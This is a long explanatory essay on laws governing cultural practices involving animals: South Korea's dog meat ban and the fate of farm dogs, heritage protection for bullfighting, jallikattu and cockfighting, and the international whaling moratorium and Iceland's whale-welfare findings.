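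Foreign criticism had little lasting effect on what people ate. The government banned the sale of dog meat in Seoul before the 1988 Olympics, but restaurants were busy again soon after the Games. According to *State of Modern South Korean Animal Cruelty Law* (2019), many people believe that the attention in 1988 and at the 2002 World Cup led South Korea to restrict cruel methods of slaughter. The criticism also caused resentment, and some Koreans called it racist. Dog farmers' associations handed out free dog meat to visiting sports fans. Humane World for Animals thinks Koreans were defending their country rather than the dish, and points to its 2023 survey, in which only 20% considered dog meat important to Korean culture. However, people may have felt differently in 1988, 35 years before the survey.

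Keeping dogs as pets probably changed more minds. By the end of 2022, about a quarter of South Korean households had a pet. They owned an estimated 4.73 million dogs, roughly ten for every dog on a meat farm. For years, many Koreans reconciled eating dogs with keeping them as pets by treating "meat dogs", usually large breeds, as a different kind of animal. Campaigners challenged this distinction by showing journalists the Labradors, poodles and beagles they found on farms. In September 2026, a Korean reporter saw muddy collars lying about a farm in Gangjin and a small caged dog still wearing one (김, 2026, *개고기, 다 끝난 줄 알았는데” 처참한 현실…생지옥에 남은 개들, 결국 어디로*).

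Dog meat consumption fell as pet-keeping grew. In a 2015 Gallup poll, 27% of South Koreans said they had eaten dog in the past year. In a later survey, cited by Anello in *Food and cultures in South Korea*, the figure was 8%. The table combines other results from Humane World for Animals, Sung and Reuters' *In South Korea, some savour last season of legal dog meat* (2026).

| Survey | Eating dog meat | Ending the practice |
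|---|---|---|
| News reports of a 2017 poll | Nearly 70% would no longer eat it | About 40% supported a ban |
| Government survey, December 2021 | 85.5% did not eat it | 55.8% thought people should stop |
| Nielsen, 2023 | 86% would not eat it | Over 57% supported a ban |
| Survey of 2,000 people just before the law passed | Over 90% did not intend to eat it | Over 80% supported a ban |

In 2017, many people who would not eat dog still opposed a ban, mainly because they thought others should be free to choose. Support for a ban then grew, but the last figure in the table may overstate it. ABC News' *South Korea sets a compensation plan for dog meat farmers* reports surveys in which about one in three South Koreans opposed the ban.

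Some of the remaining demand came from social pressure. A 2022 survey suggests that more than half of the people in their 20s who had recently eaten dog felt pressured into it by someone senior, such as their father or an older colleague.

### How the ban passed

South Korean law was inconsistent about dogs. The Livestock Industry Act counted them as livestock, so people could farm them, but the law on slaughter and meat hygiene left them out. As a result, nobody inspected the meat or set standards for killing the animals. The Korean Dog Meat Association wanted to add dogs to the slaughter and hygiene law, while animal welfare groups wanted to remove them from the Livestock Industry Act.

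In 2018, the Supreme Court of Korea made people's affection for dogs part of the legal test for cruelty. It overturned a lower court's acquittal of a farmer who had killed dogs by putting an electric device in their mouths. Sung explains that judges had to consider how society regards the species, as well as how long and how badly the animals suffered. Slaughterhouses may legally use electricity on pigs, so the same method could be lawful for one species and cruel for another. This is partly because a shock that stuns one animal may leave another conscious. But an animal's pain does not depend on how fond people are of its species, so someone concerned only with welfare would leave public affection out of the test.

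Korean campaigners, some working with foreign groups, also gave politicians a model for closing the industry. From 2015, Humane World for Animals paid dog farmers to switch to crops such as chillies and mushrooms, closing 18 farms and removing 2,190 dogs. The organisation credits this programme with much of the change in public opinion between 2015 and 2017. Those 18 farms were a small part of an industry that had more than 1,500 in 2024, but television coverage brought the closures to a much wider audience. Growing pet ownership could also explain this change in opinion.

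President Moon Jae-in, who had adopted a shelter dog, suggested in 2021 that it might be time to consider a ban. His government formed a committee of farmers, experts and animal groups. His successor, Yoon Suk Yeol, from the rival party, also supported a ban, as did Yoon's wife, Kim Keon Hee. In November 2023, Moon's party, by then in opposition, adopted the ban as official policy. On January 9, 2024, the National Assembly passed it by 208 votes to 0, according to DW's *South Korean parliament passes bill to ban dog meat trade* (2024). The public was more divided than the unanimous vote suggests. With both main parties in favour, politicians had little to gain from defending a trade whose customers were mostly elderly.

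### Penalties and compensation

*Dog Meat Consumption Act (Act No. 20195)*, a summary by the UN Environment Programme, lists animal welfare and "respect for life" as the aims of South Korea's law. Jakarta justified its ban by citing the risk of rabies. Under the South Korean law, anyone who slaughters a dog for food faces up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won (about $22,000). Breeding dogs for food or selling the meat carries up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won. The law does not punish people for eating dog meat, whereas Taiwan fines them at least NT$50,000.

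The law banned new dog farms, slaughterhouses and restaurants at once but gave existing businesses three years to close. Farmers who close early receive 600,000 won ($450) per dog, and the payment falls in stages to 225,000 won. Farmers had asked for 2 million won per dog. The owner of a farm with 450 dogs, roughly the average in the government's 2022 survey, would receive 270 million won for closing in the first stage and about 101 million won for closing in the last.

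Farms closed faster than the government expected. Ko (2026) reports in *87% of dog meat farms closed ahead of February ban* that 198 of 1,537 registered farms were still open on September 21, 2026. The number of dogs on farms had fallen to about 7,600, from 468,000 in August 2024. Officials can immediately shut a farm that lets its dogs breed, and they planned to inspect closed farms in November and December to check that none had secretly reopened. Restaurants have been slower, and only 899 of the 4,154 that must close or change their menu had done so by the end of May 2026.

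### What happened to the dogs

In August 2026, the newspaper Korea JoongAng Daily analysed government data on about 394,000 dogs from closed farms. 報新聞's *南韓狗肉禁令倒數 87%養殖場關閉 97%狗被賣出而非獲救* (2026), a Taiwanese account of that analysis, reports that farmers had sold about 381,000 of them, or 97%, for slaughter or to traders. Another 9,358 went to other farms, 623 to adopters and 498 to public shelters.

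Officials did not track the dogs after they were sold. An inspector told the news agency AFP that his job was to check that a farm was empty before the government paid (*Where are they?*, The Straits Times, 2026). Ju Yeong-bong, a former dog farmer who heads an industry association, acknowledged to AFP that people had probably "already eaten" the missing dogs.

The compensation rules help explain this result. A farmer who sold a dog to a butcher received the same compensation as one who found it a home, and could also keep the money from the sale. Farmers rushing to close in mid-2025 sold so many dogs that the price of a dog fell to between 50,000 and 80,000 won, but selling was still easier than finding an adopter. The government says it can't seize or buy dogs whose owners won't give them up, because they are private property. Public shelters had no room for the dogs, according to The Korea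 Times' *Fate of half million dogs unclear as dog meat ban nears* (2026).

The industry estimates that keeping a farm dog costs at least 1 million won a year, or 10 million over a ten-year life. At that rate, saving all 381,000 dogs would have cost at least 3.8 trillion won, or nearly $3 billion. The industry has an interest in a high estimate, but even half that sum would be far more than the compensation.

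The ban has probably still prevented many more deaths than it hastened. Before the law, the industry slaughtered about 388,000 dogs a year, so farmers sold roughly one ordinary year's supply as they closed. Without a ban, farmers would have sold those dogs for slaughter anyway and bred others to replace them. Critics can fairly fault the government for doing so little for the dogs already on farms, but those dogs' deaths are a weak argument against the ban.

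Few South Koreans want to adopt the surviving dogs. Humane World for Animals has rescued about 2,800, most of which now live abroad, and fewer than 12 found homes in South Korea. Many people live in apartments and prefer small breeds. BBC's *South Korea banned dog meat. So what happens to the dogs?* warns that dogs spared from slaughter may be put down instead. In 2024, a vice minister promised to find adopters or care facilities for dogs left after the ban takes effect, rather than euthanise them. Only 7,600 dogs are left instead of hundreds of thousands, so that promise has become much easier to keep.

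### The case against the ban

Opponents say the ban destroys livelihoods. Ju, a Christian pastor, started his dog farm in 1994 because he could not live on his church income, and he calls the ban "a betrayal". The average dog farmer in the government's survey was nearly 64, which is late to start a new trade. In March 2024, the Korean Dog Meat Association asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the law, arguing that it violates freedom of occupation, property rights and the freedom to choose what to eat. Sung expects the claim about occupation to fail, partly because many farmers joined the government's talks and accepted that the industry was in decline. This is a poor reason because those farmers could not give up other people's rights.

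Three years' notice and payment for each dog are a better answer, but they help farmers more than restaurant owners. A restaurant can get at most about 2.5 million won, less than a farmer gets for five dogs at the early rate. In *South Korea's dog meat restaurants face their final 'dog days'*, Teo (2026) interviewed Lee Deok-sung, who has sold dog stew in Seoul for 45 years and says she barely makes ends meet. Like her neighbour, she has added black goat stew to the menu, but few customers order it.

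Supporters of the ban can answer the free-choice argument by pointing out that nobody will go to prison for eating dog, but a 70-year-old who wants to eat it can no longer buy it. A more direct reply is that a diner's choice also affects the dog, which may have spent its life in a bare wire cage. But pigs also suffer for people's meals, and pork is still legal in South Korea.

The dog meat industry often compares eating dogs to eating other animals. In 2020, its association asked whether people should stop eating chickens too because they are small and cute. One reply is that people bred dogs over thousands of years to live with humans and trust them, so killing them betrays a relationship. This argument is strongest for a family pet that ended up on a farm and weaker for a dog that spent its whole life in a cage. Pigs can also become attached to people. Another reply is that the dog trade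 was unusually cruel, but rules on housing and slaughter, which the industry said it wanted, could have reduced the cruelty.

The best reply to the comparison with pigs is to accept it. If pigs and dogs suffer in similar ways, treating them differently is hard to justify, but that is as much a reason to protect pigs as to go on killing dogs. Parliament was able to protect dogs in 2024 because few voters would miss the meat. South Koreans slaughter more than 18 million pigs a year, over 45 for every dog the industry used to kill, and no party proposes to ban pork. The law also saves fewer animals when diners switch from dog to goat.

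### China's partial bans

In China too, only a minority of people eat dog meat, most commonly in parts of the south and north-east. The best-known event is the "lychee and dog meat festival" in Yulin, a city in the southern region of Guangxi. People there had long eaten dog at the summer solstice, but traders and restaurants only began promoting the festival around 2010. Campaigners estimate that 10,000 or more dogs were killed for it at its height. The city government denies organising it.

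Chinese activists were fighting the dog meat trade before Yulin became famous abroad. In April 2011, a driver near Beijing stopped a truck carrying about 500 dogs and appealed for help online. About 200 people came, and animal groups bought the dogs. Later that year, an online protest led officials in Zhejiang to cancel a dog meat fair that was supposedly 600 years old, much older than Yulin's. Yang Xiaoyun, a retired teacher, travelled to Yulin to save dogs by buying them from traders. Like Buddhists who buy captive birds to release them, she risked encouraging sellers to catch more animals.

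In February 2020, in response to the Covid-19 pandemic, China banned eating wild land animals, and the agriculture ministry then drew up a list of species that people may farm as livestock. It left dogs out, explaining that they had become companion animals. This removed a legal basis for farming dogs but did not ban selling or eating them. Shenzhen went further and banned eating dogs and cats from May 1, 2020, and neighbouring Zhuhai soon did the same. No national ban had followed by October 2025, when Humane World for Animals was still campaigning against the trade in China. The country also has no general animal welfare law under which to prosecute cruel slaughter.

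Vietnam and Indonesia have also acted against the trade town by town. Hoi An, a tourist city in Vietnam, agreed in 2021 to phase it out. In 2022, Humane Society International (now Humane World for Animals) counted bans in 17 Indonesian cities and regencies. South Korea had an advantage over China, Vietnam and Indonesia because its dogs came from large farms, which officials could register, inspect and pay to close. Elsewhere in Asia, traders mostly take dogs from the streets, steal them from homes or buy them from their owners, so paying farmers to close would do little to stop the trade.

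## Bullfighting, jallikattu and cockfighting as protected heritage

Legislators in several countries have declared bullfighting, cockfighting or jallikattu, a bull-taming sport from southern India, to be heritage, meaning a tradition that the state should keep alive. This gives these practices more protection than the dog meat trade had in South Korea, where parliament could end it with an ordinary law because no earlier law treated dog meat as part of the national culture. How well heritage status protects a practice depends on which authority granted the status and which one wants to remove it.

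### What happens to the animals

In a Spanish bullfight, a rider first drives a lance into the bull's neck and shoulder muscles, which weakens it and makes it lower its head. Assistants then stick barbed darts into its back. The matador draws the bull's charges with a cape, then pushes a sword between its shoulder blades. If that doesn't kill it, someone cuts its spinal cord with a dagger. Each fight lasts about 20 minutes, and a typical afternoon uses six bulls.

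Tamils hold jallikattu around the harvest festival of Pongal. Verdictum's *Supreme Court Upholds 'Jallikattu'* describes how handlers release a bull into a crowd of men, who try to grab it as it tries to escape. Nobody intends to kill the bull, but bulls and people sometimes die. Before India's first national ban, inspectors reported that handlers twisted and bit bulls' tails and rubbed irritants into their eyes.

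In a cockfight, owners set two roosters on each other, often with a steel blade or spur tied to the leg. In the Philippines, where the birds usually wear long blades, one often dies within minutes.

### What heritage status does

Most countries that allow these practices also ban cruelty to animals, so the practices need an exemption. Heritage listing is separate from this exemption. French criminal law punishes serious cruelty with up to three years in prison, but exempts bullfights and cockfights in places with an unbroken local tradition of them. A bullfight is therefore legal in Nîmes but a crime in Paris. The culture ministry added bullfighting to the national heritage inventory in 2011 and removed it after campaigners sued. Bullfights continued because the exemption still applied.

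The best-known heritage lists belong to UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural organisation. Its 2003 convention on intangible heritage requires member countries to draw up inventories of living traditions, take steps to safeguard them and involve the communities that practise them. The convention recognises only traditions compatible with human rights, mutual respect between communities and sustainable development. It does not mention animal welfare, so cruelty to animals does not clearly disqualify a tradition. UNESCO has listed falconry and camel racing but not bullfighting. Spain's conservative Popular Party put a motion supporting a bullfighting nomination to a committee of the lower house of parliament. A listing would bring prestige but would not exempt anyone from a country's cruelty laws.

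### Spain's heritage law against Catalonia's ban

Catalonia's parliament voted to ban bullfighting in 2010 but exempted the *correbous*, traditional bull runs in which the crowd provokes the bull but does not kill it. In some of them, burning torches are fixed to the bull's horns. The exemption made it easier for critics to argue that Catalan nationalists objected less to bullfighting's cruelty than to its status as a symbol of Spain.

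Supporters of bullfighting responded to Catalonia's 2010 ban with a petition for a national heritage law. It gathered 500,165 signatures, according to *The 'No Es Mi Cultura' Popular Legislative Initiative reaches Congress Plenary* by AnimaNaturalis, a group that campaigns against bullfighting. Parliament passed the law in 2013, and it helped to defeat the ban in Spain's Constitutional Court in 2016. The court's press notice, Tribunal Constitucional's *Nota informativa Nº 85/2016* (2016), explains that Catalonia may regulate public shows but that its ban had undermined the national government's power to preserve the common cultural heritage.

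The court was deciding who may ban bullfights, not whether they are cruel. In a dissent published by the Tribunal Constitucional (2016), one judge objected that the majority had treated the case as a mere conflict of powers. The judge thought the ban also expressed a cultural view, about how people should treat other sentient beings. This objection is strong because, if attachment to bullfighting counts as culture, revulsion at it should too, and the 2013 law protects only the attachment.

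The Balearic Islands tried a compromise in 2017, allowing bullfights but forbidding anyone to injure the bull. The court struck down the main parts of that law too. However, no promoter brought bullfights back to Barcelona in the years after the court lifted the ban.

In 2025, a second petition, with 664,777 valid signatures, asked parliament to repeal the heritage law. Deputies refused to consider it by 169 votes to 57, with 118 abstentions, according to AnimaNaturalis' *PSOE aligns with far-Right, leaves ‘No Es Mi Cultura’ ILP without debate* (2025). The governing Socialists' abstention was decisive, as the petition would have won by 175 to 169 if all the abstainers had voted in favour. *El Congreso rechaza debatir la derogación de la protección cultural* reports that the Socialists said culture is neither imposed nor repealed by decree. But parliament had created bullfighting's heritage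 status by passing a law, and could end it in the same way. Repeal would have removed the main obstacle to regional bans, though it would not itself have banned any bullfights.

Spanish officials also recognise smaller festivals. AnimaNaturalis' *Documentamos la crueldad del Toro Jubilo de Medinaceli* (2026) reports that the Toro Jubilo festival in Medinaceli is officially an "asset of cultural interest". On November 14, 2026, a bull again ran in the town square with fire on its horns.

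### Colombia and Mexico turn against bullfighting

Heritage status gave much weaker protection in Colombia. The country's 1989 animal cruelty law exempted bullfights, but from 2010 the Constitutional Court allowed them only in places that could show an unbroken tradition, according to Radiónica's *La histórica ley que prohíbe las corridas de toros*. Congress made the bullfighting fair in Manizales national heritage in 2006. It did the same for the *corralejas* of Sincelejo in 2009, according to the Gaceta del Congreso (2025). In a corraleja, members of the public face the bull in a makeshift ring.

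In 2024, Colombia's Congress passed a ban on bullfighting that takes effect after a three-year transition. Congreso de Colombia's *Ley 2385 de 2024* (2024) gives its purpose as a "cultural transformation" based on respect for animal life. President Gustavo Petro refused to describe killing sentient animals for fun as culture, according to 2LT's *Court rejects appeal as Colombia phases out bullfighting, cockfighting* (2025). The law exempted corralejas and cockfights, but in September 2025 the Constitutional Court struck down those exemptions and upheld the ban. It also rejected the argument that the law violated bullfighters' freedom of artistic expression. Farnetano's *Corte ratifica prohibición de coleo, corridas, corralejas y peleas de gallos* (2026) reports that a later ruling dismissed complaints about the right to work and that all these practices are due to end in 2027.

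The company that runs bullfights in Cali called off its 2026 season without waiting for the deadline, and the Manizales season is in doubt, according to El Espectador's *Temporadas taurinas en Cali y Manizales están en incertidumbre por restricciones legales* (2026). A national law had recognized bullfighting in Manizales as heritage, as one did in Spain. In Spain a region tried to override the national parliament, whereas in Colombia the body that had granted the status reversed its decision.

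Mexico City tried to preserve bullfighting without injuring the bulls. Its March 2025 decree, reproduced in Ibero's *Corridas de toros sin violencia* (2025), allows only capes, limits each bull to 15 minutes and requires organisers to return the animal to its owner alive. The fine for each bull injured or killed is roughly 226,000 to 339,000 pesos ($11,000 to $17,000). Three months later, the company that runs Plaza México, the world's largest bullring, permanently cancelled bullfights there. It called a bullfight without violence "technically and legally unfeasible", according to AnimaNaturalis' *One year without blood in the world's largest bullring* (2026).

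AnimaNaturalis takes the company's statement as an admission that there is no bullfight without torture and death. The statement is weaker evidence than that, because a business fighting the new rules has reason to describe them as a ban. Portuguese bullfighters wound the bull but do not kill it in the ring, and promoters in California stage events with Velcro-tipped darts. Bloodless bullfights are possible, but they may not satisfy a crowd of 42,000 who grew up with traditional ones.

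The same decree left cockfights exempt. Mexico's Congress passed the country's first national animal welfare law in November 2026. The law recognises animals as sentient and bans dogfights, but leaves bullfights and cockfights to the states, according to Quadratín Guerrero's *Ley de bienestar animal no prohíbe corridas de toros* (2026).

Both sides claim to have gained from the law. The bullfighting industry sees a chance to bring back lost events (Diario de Yucatán's *Nueva ley de bienestar animal deja en manos de los estados regular* (2026)). Campaigners say the states have a year to pass rules that progressively increase protection (CAS International's *Historic animal welfare law in Mexico* (2026)). If the campaigners describe the law correctly, a state that loosened its rules would risk a lawsuit.

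### Why India's Supreme Court changed its answer on jallikattu

In May 2014, two judges of India's Supreme Court banned jallikattu and bullock-cart races. In January 2017, huge crowds protested against the ban in Tamil Nadu, demonstrating for about a week on the main beach in Chennai, the state capital. The state government then amended the national animal cruelty act, as it applies in the state, to exempt jallikattu. In May 2023, five judges of the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the amendment.

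| | 2014 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Law in force | The national cruelty act, which overrode a 2009 state law on jallikattu | The national act as the state had amended it, with the president's assent |
| Suffering | Events cause needless pain, and bulls are unsuited to them | The state's new rules greatly reduce the pain |
| Culture | Tradition does not excuse cruelty | The legislature decides what counts as heritage |
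| Rights | The constitution's protection of life extends to animals | No precedent gives animals fundamental rights |

The change in the law explains much of the reversal. In India, both the national parliament and the states can legislate on cruelty to animals. If their laws conflict, the national one prevails unless the president has approved the state's version. Tamil Nadu's 2017 amendment had that approval, which its 2009 law had lacked. The later judges could therefore agree that the events were illegal in 2014 and still allow them in 2023. Bose (2023), writing for all five judges, describes the earlier ruling as applying the cruelty act as it then stood.

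The 2023 judges also trusted the state more than the 2014 judges had. On whether jallikattu is heritage, they wrote that "we will not disrupt the view of the legislature" (quoted in Lal, *SC backs TN position on Jallikattu*). They assumed that organisers would follow the new rules, whereas the 2014 judges had relied on inspectors' reports of what people did to the bulls. Chakraborty (2023), in *Supreme Court flip allowing controversial animal sports shifts responsibility for policing cruelty*, argues that the ruling makes officials, rather than courts, responsible for preventing cruelty. These officials have little reason to be strict, because they answer to a government that gave in to mass protests for jallikattu.

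### Cockfighting in the Philippines and Puerto Rico

Cockfighting is legal and very popular in the Philippines. A 1974 presidential decree calls it a traditional recreation that should help to preserve Filipino heritage, and allows it in licensed cockpits on Sundays, public holidays and at local fiestas. The country's animal welfare act bans dogfights and horse fights by name but not cockfights. In 2022, the government stopped online betting on cockfights after people ran up large debts and more than 30 people connected with the sport disappeared, but it continued to allow live cockfights. Cockfighting's status as heritage has protected it from objections about cruelty but not about gambling.

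Puerto Rico, a US territory, recognised cockfighting as a cultural right in 2007. Every US state had banned it by 2008, and in 2018 Congress extended the federal ban to the territories, effective December 2019. The island's leaders objected that the ban would destroy thousands of jobs, and passed a law letting cockfights continue if the birds and equipment did not cross state or territorial borders. A federal appeals court upheld the ban in 2021, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

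Puerto Ricans can fairly complain about how Congress made this decision, because they cannot vote for president and their only representative in Congress cannot vote on the final passage of laws. But that does not show that the decision was wrong.

### The argument from tradition

Age is a weak reason to protect a practice. Bear-baiting was centuries old when the British parliament banned it in 1835, but its age did not reduce the bears' suffering. Many traditions are also younger than their defenders suggest. Matadors have fought on foot in roughly the modern style only since the eighteenth century. Supporters of jallikattu trace it to Tamil poems about 2,000 years old, but India's Supreme Court was satisfied that it had existed for at least a century.

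A better argument is that the practice matters deeply to people now and losing it would damage their sense of identity. The Tamil protests show that this can be true. But the claim is often made on behalf of a whole nation, and polls do not support that broader claim. In a 2015 Ipsos MORI poll for World Animal Protection, a campaign group, 58% of Spaniards aged 16 to 65 opposed bullfighting and 19% supported it. The Spanish culture ministry found that only about 8% of people had attended any bull event in 2018–19. AnimaNaturalis cites a poll in which 73% of Mexico City residents supported a total ban, and about three-quarters of people in France wanted one in a 2022 Ifop poll.

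Campaign groups commissioned or publicised some of these polls, and national figures can hide strong support in places like Nîmes. Unpopularity alone is also a poor reason for a ban. Few people go to the opera, for example, and earlier court cases on religious slaughter show why minorities need protection from majority taste. The polls do show that opponents of bullfighting are part of Spanish and Mexican culture too. Since both sides can call the culture theirs, appealing to it cannot settle the dispute.

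Even if everyone in a society loved one of these traditions, it would still harm an animal that does not share in its rewards. Unlike the matador, who accepts the risk of being gored in return for fame and money, the bull does not choose to take part. Defenders need to show that the meaning people find in the event outweighs the bull's suffering, and that a gentler version could not provide the same meaning. Jallikattu is more likely to pass this test than bullfighting because the men could still grapple with a bull that nobody had hurt beforehand, though a crowd might frighten it anyway.

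Lawmakers are rarely consistent about which traditions they restrict. Catalonia banned bullfights but still allowed festivals in which burning material is attached to a bull's horns. Mexico City passed protections for bulls used in fights that did not cover roosters. Under Article 13 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, governments must consider animal welfare while respecting cultural traditions and regional heritage, but the article doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other.

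The best defence of bullfighting appeals to welfare rather than tradition. A fighting bull usually lives for at least four years, mostly on open pasture, while many beef cattle die before they are two, often after months in a crowded feedlot. The bull may well have the better life overall, so someone who eats feedlot beef is in a poor position to condemn bullfighting as cruel. However, bulls could be raised on pasture without later being stabbed with lances and swords. If only ticket sales can pay for those years on pasture, ending bullfights would mean fewer such bulls, but never being born does not harm a bull.

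## International rules on whales, seals and farm animal welfare

Spain's national parliament could protect bullfighting from a regional ban, but no higher parliament can overrule Norway on whaling. A government that objects to how another country treats animals can negotiate a treaty with it, as governments have tried for whales; refuse to import the products, as they have tried for seals; or help write voluntary standards and hope that others follow them, as they have tried for farm animals.

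### The whaling moratorium and the ways around it

Commercial whalers killed an estimated 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, according to Statista's *Whaling no end in sight*. In 1946, whaling nations signed a convention that created the International Whaling Commission (IWC). The convention's stated purpose is to conserve whale stocks so that the whaling industry can develop in an orderly way. For decades, members set quotas far too high, and the populations of one species after another collapsed.

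By 1982, many countries that did not hunt whales had joined the International Whaling Commission. That year, members voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. *International Whaling Commission*, a page by the US agency NOAA Fisheries, describes this moratorium as a temporary ban in response to overhunting. The members promised to review it by 1990 using the best scientific advice.

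The convention leaves governments several ways to keep whaling.

| Country | Legal route | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Objection | A member that objects to a new rule within 90 days need not follow it |
| Iceland | Reservation | Iceland left in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 on condition that the moratorium would not bind it |
| Japan, until 2019 | Scientific permits | Article VIII lets a government license its own people to kill whales for research |
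| Japan, since 2019 | Withdrawal | The IWC's rules bind only its members |

Iceland had not objected to the whaling moratorium in 1982, so it could no longer exempt itself by objecting, as Norway had. Members accepted its return with a reservation to the moratorium by a margin of one vote, and the Animal Welfare Institute (2018), an American campaign group, still calls the reservation disputed. The criticism is reasonable, because a deadline for objections means little if a country can leave and rejoin without the rule it dislikes.

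The whaling countries also had a fair complaint. In 1992, the IWC's own scientific committee advised that minke whales, the smallest species that commercial whalers hunt, were numerous enough in the Antarctic and the North Atlantic to withstand some hunting. The commission refused to allow any, according to EBSCO's *Norway Resumes Whaling in Defiance of International Ban*. The following year, the committee's chairman resigned in protest and Norway resumed commercial whaling. In 2010, members failed to agree on a ten-year truce in which the IWC would have accepted some whaling in return for smaller catches.

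Japan also objected in 1982 but withdrew its objection when the United States threatened to shut its boats out of American fishing grounds. It then issued permits to kill whales for research. Article VIII requires researchers to process the whales as far as practicable, so Japan could legally sell the meat, and many observers considered the research a cover for commercial whaling.

Australia challenged Japan's Antarctic whaling programme at the International Court of Justice. Japan planned to kill about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year under the programme. On March 31, 2014, the judges ruled against Japan by 12 votes to 4. They accepted that the work could broadly count as science, but asked whether the number of whales was reasonable for its stated aims. Japan had hardly considered methods that did not kill whales, and it kept its targets unchanged even though its ships caught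 far fewer whales than planned. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers from it. The judges ordered Japan to cancel the programme's permits.

The ruling covered only one programme, and the judges did not decide whether killing whales is wrong. The next day, Norway announced that it would keep its quota of 1,286 whales (The Nordic Page, *Norway Keeps Whaling Quota, Environmentalists React*, 2014). Norway relied on its objection, not on research permits, so the ruling did not affect it. Japan complied, then started a smaller Antarctic programme in 2015 with a quota of 333 minke whales.

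In 2018, Japan proposed a return to commercial whaling, lost the vote by 41 to 27, and announced that it would leave the IWC. The withdrawal took effect on June 30, 2019, according to the Fisheries Agency of Japan. Japan resumed commercial whaling the next month, but only in its own waters, and gave up the Antarctic hunt. Before leaving the treaty, it had been killing roughly 600 whales a year under scientific permits. In 2023, it killed 294, according to ThePrint.

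### From whale numbers to whale suffering

Japan defends its whale hunt mainly by arguing that its catch limits are small relative to whale populations. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan cites, for example, limits of 167 minke whales out of an estimated population of about 21,000 (0.8%) and 60 fin whales out of about 19,300 (0.3%). If those estimates are roughly right, hunting on this scale will not wipe out either species. Officials also appeal to culture, though whale meat was never a staple for most Japanese people, and consumption peaked in the early 1960s.

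Opponents have therefore relied more on the argument that whales suffer when they are killed. This objection applies however many whales there are, whereas conservation alone could justify only a temporary ban. The concern is not entirely new, since IWC members banned non-exploding harpoons in commercial whaling in the early 1980s.

The best evidence comes from Iceland, where whalers hunt fin whales, the second-largest animals on Earth. They fire a harpoon with a grenade meant to explode inside the whale's chest. In 2022, the government ordered inspections on board. The official report on whale welfare that season, Jónasdóttir's *Velferð hvala við veiðar á langreyðum á Íslandi 2022*, compares the results with data a Norwegian vet collected in 2014.

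| | 2014 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Whales observed | 50 | 58 |
| Died instantly | 84% | 59% |
| Median time to death for the others | 8 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| Longest time to death | 15 minutes | 2 hours |

In 2022, whalers caught 148 whales and shot 36 of them more than once. Another whale swam off with a harpoon in its back after the line broke, and the crew chased it for five hours without catching it.

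These times are approximate because observers count a whale as dead when its jaw and flippers go slack and it stops moving. A whale may convulse while unconscious, which makes its death look slower than it was, or lie still while conscious, which makes it look faster. Simmonds, science director of the campaign group OceanCare, reports that five whales that convulsed probably lost consciousness at once or very quickly. Counting those five would raise the share of instantaneous deaths to 67%, but about a third of the whales would still have died slowly.

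In June 2023, Iceland's expert council on animal welfare, Fagráð um velferð dýra, concluded in *Álit fagráðs um velferð dýra á hvalveiðum* (2023) that the country's whaling method was incompatible with its animal welfare act. The council found that better marksmanship would probably not solve the problem, because video showed that gunners generally hit the recommended part of the body, and neither the weather nor the choice of gunner made a decisive difference. Reloading takes at least seven minutes, and in practice crews needed 10 to 22 minutes between shots. Crews also cannot tell from the ship whether a whale has a calf, which would have little chance of surviving without its mother.

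According to the Norwegian expert who trained Iceland's gunners, only about 0.5% of whales in Norway's hunt need a second shot. The council rejected comparisons with Norway because Norwegians hunt minke whales, which weigh six or seven tonnes, while a fin whale weighs 50 to 70 tonnes. This difference also makes the Icelandic data weak evidence that Norway's hunt is equally cruel.

The fisheries minister, Svandís Svavarsdóttir, said in the Ministry of Industries' *Response to MAST Report on Monitoring of Whaling in 2022* (2023) that industries that cannot guarantee animal welfare belong in the past. She suspended the whale hunt until the end of August 2023. Parliament's ombudsman later found that the suspension lacked a sufficiently clear legal basis.

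Iceland's food and veterinary authority had found no breach of the law because the whalers used the best methods known, according to IFLScience's *Whales hunted in Iceland experience slow agonizing deaths report finds*. The council asked whether even the best method was good enough. In July 2026, Árnason reported in *„Galið að komast að þessari niðurstöðu* that the authority had again found no breach, in the case of a fin whale that whalers shot four times and that took 31 minutes to die.

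Whalers can answer that their animals live free until the hunt, while most farm animals do not, and that one whale provides a lot of meat. If, for illustration, a fin whale yields 10 tonnes and a chicken 2 kg, one whale provides as much meat as 5,000 chickens, many of which would have lived in crowded sheds. This is a serious argument if people who give up whale would eat chicken instead. But Iceland sends most of its fin whale meat to Japan, where it is a minor speciality and most buyers already eat plenty of other meat and fish. One whale therefore probably spares far fewer than 5,000 chickens.

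### Whaling in 2026

Iceland, Japan and Norway still allow commercial whaling, but low demand limits it more than the quotas do. Norwegian whalers killed 418 minke whales in 2026, about a quarter of their quota of 1,641, according to Ekolist.cz's *Norští rybáři ulovili za letošní sezonu 418 plejtváků malých* (2026). Japan's initial limit for 2026 was 412 whales: 145 minke, 153 Bryde's, 56 sei and 58 fin whales, according to the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Initial allocations of TAC for 2026*. Japan added fin whales to the list in 2024.

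Iceland's last active whaling company, Hvalur, killed 93 fin whales in a 94-day season. Its quota was 150, but Skessuhorn's *Hvalveiðum sumarsins er lokið* (2026) explains that 34 of those had to be caught off eastern Iceland, too far from the whaling station, so the practical limit was 116. Bad weather also kept the boats in port for 25 days. The quota follows the Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *Whaling advice in 2026*, which recommended catching 28% fewer fin whales than before.

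Iceland may be the next country to stop whaling. *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the government plans to submit a whaling bill in February 2027 that could include a ban, though it is still considering other options. Kristján Loftsson, who heads the whaling company Hvalur, expects to survive the bill, as he has survived earlier ones. In a poll commissioned by a conservation group and cited in *Iceland's Last Whaling Company Shrugs Off Threat Of Permanent Ban* (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2026), 41% of Icelanders opposed whaling and a third supported it.

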